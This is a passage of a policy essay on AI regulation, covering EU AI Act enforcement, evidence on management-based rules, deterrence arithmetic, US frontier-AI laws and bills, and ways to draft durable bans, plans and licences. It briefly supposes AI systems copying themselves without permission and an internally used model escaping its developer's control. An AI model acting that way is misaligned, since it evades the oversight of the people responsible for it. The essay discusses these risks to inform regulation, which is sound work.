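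In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described safety incidents at AI companies as the AI Act's first enforcement test, which concerns process duties. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices. The Commission has only asked questions, and some incidents may fall outside the Act because it generally exempts tests that developers run before releasing a model. But the AI Office used its powers within four months of gaining them, on a duty that binds some of the world's most valuable companies.

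Banned practices may be in use despite the lack of cases. For its review, the Commission sorted 3,791 AI incidents from an OECD database, collected mostly from media reports between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those, or some 760, either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough to check. Some appeared to match a ban, including live facial recognition and emotion recognition at work. However, the database is global, its summaries are short, and most of the period came before the bans applied. The incidents are evidence that such practices exist somewhere, which is a reason to expect at least a few cases in Europe once authorities start looking.

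### Evidence that process duties work

The evidence for process duties is better, although it comes from older fields than AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied process duties in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They argue that such rules can work well when firms differ greatly and regulators find it hard to measure results directly. Both conditions hold for many AI systems. A bank's credit model and a hospital's triage tool need different precautions, and an inspector cannot easily see discrimination in a single decision.

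Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, measured how management-based rules affected pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The states did not tell plants how much to cut or how to do it. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere.

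Suppose plants in states with planning laws cut their releases from 100,000 pounds to 70,000, while similar plants in other states cut theirs to 80,000. The estimated effect of the planning laws would be 10,000 pounds, because the plants would probably have cut the other 20,000 anyway. Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more than others, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste in the first place.

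States that adopt planning laws may differ in other ways, such as having stronger environmental groups, which could explain part of the gap. The plants also reported their own releases, so some of the improvement may not reflect an actual drop in pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

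Nobody seems to have measured how common social scoring or emotion recognition at work was in Europe before the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, so nobody can calculate how far either has fallen.

Process duties also require more work from regulators. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that officials have to intervene at several stages of production and deal with disagreement about what counts as good management. Countries that have not yet appointed anyone to enforce a list of eight bans would struggle to check thousands of risk assessments. If legislators had kept the high-risk duties on schedule, many of those duties might have been enforced as poorly as the bans.

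### Deterrence without cases

Supporters of bans can reply that an effective ban produces no cases because firms obey it. Few people would call a ban on selling organs useless just because a country had never prosecuted anyone for it.

How plausible this is depends on the size of the firm. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion earns €1 million a year from a banned feature. The maximum fine is €70 million, so if the company expected to pay all of it, a 1.4% chance of being caught each year would cancel out the expected profit. If it expected a fine of €5 million, the chance would have to reach 20%. For the start-up with a turnover of €2 million, a feature that earned €100,000 a year would be profitable unless the chance was above 71%, even at the maximum fine. A large company might therefore obey a rarely enforced ban, while a small one has less reason to. An app maker in the British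 Virgin Islands may not expect to pay any fine.

State bans in the US could have effects that court records miss. In September 2025, a month after Illinois adopted its ban on AI therapy, the Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for legal clarity. The Texas act gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. A company that removes a forbidden feature in that time may never be sued, so a count of lawsuits would understate the act's effect.

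Researchers could look for deterrence in several ways:

- **Compare versions of a product.** If a supplier removed emotion recognition from its European software in early 2025 but still sells it in the United States, the ban is the likely reason. If it removed the feature everywhere in 2022, it isn't.
- **Compare countries.** If firms respond to the risk of a fine, banned practices should fall faster in Denmark, whose authorities were in place by August 2025, than in Austria, which had none in June 2026. Bennear's method would suit this well.
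- **Try to buy the product.** Researchers could pose as a European employer and ask 50 suppliers for software that reads job applicants' faces. If ten offered it, deterrence would be weak, whatever the statute says.
- **Read the police reports.** National authorities must report every year on the use of live facial recognition. Few approvals in a country whose police had wanted the technology would suggest that the ban restrains them.

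The last test has a blind spot, because police may not report unlawful live searches like those in New Orleans.

### From survival to less harm

Withdrawing a product does not necessarily reduce harm. Someone in Illinois who loses access to a therapy app may find a human therapist, go without help, or confide in a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy. The ban would have worked in the first case and might have made things worse in the others.

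A rule's benefit depends on how much harm it prevents each year and how long it lasts. Suppose a ban stops 90% of a practice that injures 100 people a year, and a process duty prevents 5% of the injuries from a more common practice that injures 10,000. The ban would prevent 90 injuries a year and the duty 500. Over ten years the ban would prevent 900 injuries, which the duty would match in less than two years, even if it were then repealed. But the duty would prevent no injuries if legislators postponed it and then repealed it before it took effect.

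Judged only by survival, the ban succeeds and the duty fails in both cases. To choose between them, a legislator would also need to know how many people each would protect while it lasted.

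## Choosing the form of rules for frontier AI

Legislators have cut or postponed many process duties on AI since 2025, but duties on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have held or grown. California, New York and Illinois adopted such duties, and EU legislators kept the start date for the AI Act's frontier duties while postponing its high-risk duties. A legislator who wants a lasting rule for frontier models therefore has less reason to choose a ban than the rest of the Act's history would suggest.

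### Four sets of duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from January 2027.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit duty covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), and they must publish a redacted audit report. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's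 landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) traces the whistleblower protections to California's law and the registration and fees to New York's.

The EU AI Act places duties on every developer of a general-purpose model, but the heaviest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

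| Law | Start | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure and whistleblower duties January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office can investigate |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. But most of these duties are too new to count as durable. Only California's and the EU's apply so far, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

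### Why they have lasted so far

These duties bind very few firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a similar federal bill, said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The EU's AI literacy duty, by contrast, gave firms in every sector a reason to object.

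The cost is also small for the firms concerned. If the paperwork, staff and audit cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required one.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it and called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures repeated by the website AnIntent (2026). A company that already pays for safety tests may gain when its competitors have to pay too, much as the makers of CFCs gained from the Montreal Protocol.

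That support has limits. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the leading bill in Congress and would arguably make it harder than it is now to legally stop the release of a dangerous model. Developers that accept a duty to publish a plan may still resist a legal power to stop their releases.

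Pressure on frontier rules also changed direction in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had until then mostly dismissed AI's security risks and tried to override state safety laws, and describes a remarkable shift afterwards. The state duties have therefore had an easier year than the EU's high-risk duties, but they might do worse once the alarm fades.

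The surviving rules for frontier AI are duties partly because costly bans on frontier models failed before they took effect, so it is unknown whether those bans would have lasted. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

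### The campaign for red lines

Some campaigners want bans anyway. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Examples that supporters discuss include controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely.

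One argument for bans is that some harms are irreversible. A regulator can fine a firm for discriminatory hiring software and order it to fix the problem, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can keep copies whatever a court later decides. A duty to document such risks may produce accurate records without preventing the harm.

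A ban is also easier to explain to voters and other governments. Two rival states could more easily agree to prohibit AI from launching nuclear weapons than agree on what counts as adequate risk management. Repealing such a ban would be as embarrassing as reopening the asbestos ban was for the EPA.

A ban on superintelligence would face more opposition than one on social scoring. Several large companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and investors have funded them to do so. The closest precedent among older bans may be the 14-day limit on embryo research, which came under pressure once laboratories got close to it. Campaigners therefore have a reason to hurry, since a ban on superintelligence will be harder to pass once a company is close to building it.

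### Why a frontier ban is hard to write

Most bans that have lasted name a product or a use, such as PCBs or social scoring. Catastrophic risk from AI is not limited to one use, because the same model that helps a vaccine researcher plan an experiment may help someone else make a virus more dangerous. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little, because making them is already illegal. To prevent the harm, legislators have to restrict what a model can do, and they need a way to measure its capabilities.

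Training compute is the easiest measure to use, but it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2029, well below a threshold fixed at the earlier figure. Meanwhile, many harmless models might exceed that threshold.

Testing the abilities directly is better in principle, but the science is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Even a fairly good test would cause political trouble. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. On average it would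 stop 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones. Three-quarters of the stopped models would be safe, and their developers would have a strong argument for an easier test.

Process duties depend on the same science. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposals for a federal law because severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and other key requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist", so the obligations are really a sequence of steps. Missing tests weaken every form of rule, but the important difference between the forms is what firms may do until the tests exist.

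For the same reason, some analysts prefer disclosure to stricter rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument is stronger for risks that society can correct after they appear than for the irreversible ones that worry the red-line campaigners.

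### What Congress has in front of it

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main form | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
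| FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan revised it in November | Process duties, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December | Licence, with approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Binding safety standards and process duties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

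The July version of FRONTIER shows how many adjustable parts a frontier law can have. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it before release. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must let a licensed verifier assess its safeguards continuously.

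The July bill would also have let the Commerce Secretary temporarily ban a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Firms that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that firms would have to report require no actual harm.

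This bill made the process duties permanent and the bans temporary. A ban that expires is easier to accept and harder to abuse, but it would lapse if a new Secretary did nothing.

SAFE is stricter. Hashim and colleagues consider it the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI progress, because the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of research. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, even if the statute doesn't use the word "ban". In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, but none of the three current bills would override stronger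 state rules.

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a ban with a test attached. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One purpose listed in the bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress test data on which to base later rules. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent oversight, which could include licensing, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

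### A licence with no statute behind it

The United States already has something like a licence for frontier models. President Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 2 June 2026, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

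*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts this history. The think tank often criticises Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the administration has no explicit authority from Congress and keeps its framework for developers secret, so a president could favour one company over another or attach political conditions to a release. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

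These arrangements could also change with the next president or earlier, like the rules on pathogen research. So could the White House's SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Illinois will require audits a year later, but the duty will be in a statute.

### One rule, three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to stop developers from releasing a model that would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It could write the rule in three ways:

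- **Plan.** A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for preventing its models from giving such help, and must follow the plan.
- **Ban.** No developer may release a model that fails the test in the annex. In the test, novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. A model fails if novices who use it complete more than twice as many steps as novices who have only a search engine.
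- **Licence.** No developer may release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the regulator has licensed it. The regulator must refuse if the model would give such help.

Suppose novices with a search engine complete four of the task's 20 steps, and novices with a new model complete nine. Under the plan, the developer sets its own limit, and may release the model if that limit is ten steps. Under the ban, it may not release the model, because the limit is eight. Under the licence, the regulator decides, and might allow release only to approved laboratories.

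| | Plan | Ban | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Postponed** | Legislators wait for guidance on what a plan must contain | Legislators wait for a laboratory to validate the test | Legislators let firms release models until the regulator has enough staff |
| **Narrowed** | They raise the revenue threshold to $5 billion | They change "twice" to "three times" | The regulator issues a general licence for updates to approved models |
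| **Unenforced** | Nobody checks whether the developer follows its plan | The regulator accepts the developer's own results | The regulator approves every application |

The ban is easy to narrow. If legislators changed "twice" to "three times", the limit would rise from eight steps to twelve and the new model would become legal. Few voters read annexes, and the ban's defenders would have to explain the laboratory test before they could show that the change had weakened the ban. Public attention therefore protects a ban that depends on a laboratory score much less than it protects a ban on undressing apps.

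A developer can weaken its plan without a change in the law by raising the limit the plan sets. The legislature could reduce that risk by writing the limit into law, which would turn part of the plan into a ban. An annual compliance audit would not solve the problem, because the developer could pass it by following a weak plan.

The licence is the only one of the three drafts under which government delay stops a release. If the regulator has hired nobody by the start date, no model can get a licence. Developers therefore have a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, but also to demand that applications count as approved after, say, 90 days without an answer. An understaffed regulator would then license models that nobody had examined, though legislators could still describe the law as a strict licensing system.

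### Choosing the details

The details of these drafts may affect durability more than how they are labelled. A fixed start date is the simplest protection against the delay that hit the EU's high-risk duties, but it helps only if the rule can work by then. The EU's dates were also fixed until legislators reopened the law. Under SAFE the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. A developer that released a new model every four months would release four before then. An earlier date would cover more models, but the rules would be rougher and lead to more mistakes.

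Legislators can also decide in advance what happens if a standard or test is late. The American policy on pathogen research keeps flagged projects paused in the meantime. In 1984, Congress provided that if EPA missed its deadlines for hazardous waste treatment standards, a ban on dumping the untreated waste in landfills would start automatically, which gave industry a reason to want the standards finished.

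For frontier AI, a strict default would forbid the release of models above the threshold until the official test was ready. If the test took years, one slow agency could hold up useful products across the economy, which would create the kind of organised, angry opposition that has ended other bans. A milder default might last longer. If the official test were late, a developer could release a model only after an outside evaluator had tested it with the best available method and published the result.

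Putting a rule in statute protects it from the next head of an agency, as the history of the asbestos and accident rules suggests, so it matters which parts the statute contains. The July version of FRONTIER left the minimum contents of a safety framework, the licensing of verifiers and the definition of a major change to a model to three sets of regulations, each due within 180 days. It also let the regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but did not mention lowering them. The computing power needed for a given ability tends to fall, so legislators who expect that trend would want the regulator to be able to lower the computing threshold. The drawback of putting more in the statute is that a busy legislature may leave an outdated number in place for decades.

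Covering few firms reduces opposition but misses some dangers. FRONTIER's "large" tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would not need a safety framework. Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that a law aimed at only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A small group of firms can also organise opposition easily. If all five companies under a rule come to dislike it, they can campaign against it without a trade association, and they can afford a long campaign. A threshold based on spending alone would cover the laboratory with no sales, but it would also burden some firms that have not yet earned anything.

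Narrow exceptions matter most when they concern large customers or the developer's own work. A rule about "release" does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, although such a model could escape the company's control or be stolen. SAFE would require tests before internal use as well. An exception for models already on the market would repeat the loophole in the EU's high-risk rules and reward firms that hurried. Some exceptions are justified. Biologists who design vaccines may need AI capabilities that the public should not have, and a ban that denied them access would turn them into opponents. Legislators could let such an exception expire after two years so that its users must justify it again, but each renewal would give lobbyists another chance to widen it.

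### The price of a rule that lasts

Durability is valuable only if the rule is good. Suppose a rule brings 10 units of benefit a year if lawmakers are right about the danger and does 10 units of harm a year if they are wrong. A very durable version lasts ten years in either case. If the rule is easy to change, a legislature repeals it after two years if lawmakers were wrong, but there is also a 50% chance that a deregulating government repeals it after two years if they were right.

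If a rule's drafters are right, the durable version yields 100 units and the changeable one 60 on average. If they are wrong, the durable version loses 100 units and the changeable one loses 20. With a 70% chance of being right, the durable version is slightly better, at 40 units against 36. With a 50% chance, it is much worse, at 0 against 20. The two are equal at a two-thirds chance.

The result depends on the invented numbers, especially the assumption that a wrong rule does as much harm as a right one does good. If a rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, a much lower chance of being right would justify making it durable. If a mistaken ban would delay medical research for ten years, the chance would have to be higher.

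Legislators could therefore make the parts they are sure of hard to change and leave the rest open. They might be confident that nobody should release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, but much less confident about a limit of eight steps in a laboratory task. They could put the prohibition in the statute and the test in regulations that an agency must update every year. To keep the agency from quietly weakening the test, the law could require it to publish how many existing models would pass and fail each new version. For example, if the agency changed "twice" to "three times", it would have to report that the model that took novices through nine steps had become legal.

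A ban should also permit research that could show it is wrong, which the 1976 prohibitions on recombinant DNA experiments did not. A law could stop developers from releasing a model but let approved researchers keep gathering evidence about it in secure conditions. The superintelligence statement contains a weaker version of this idea. Its ban would end when scientists agreed that the work was safe, but they would need some way to find out.
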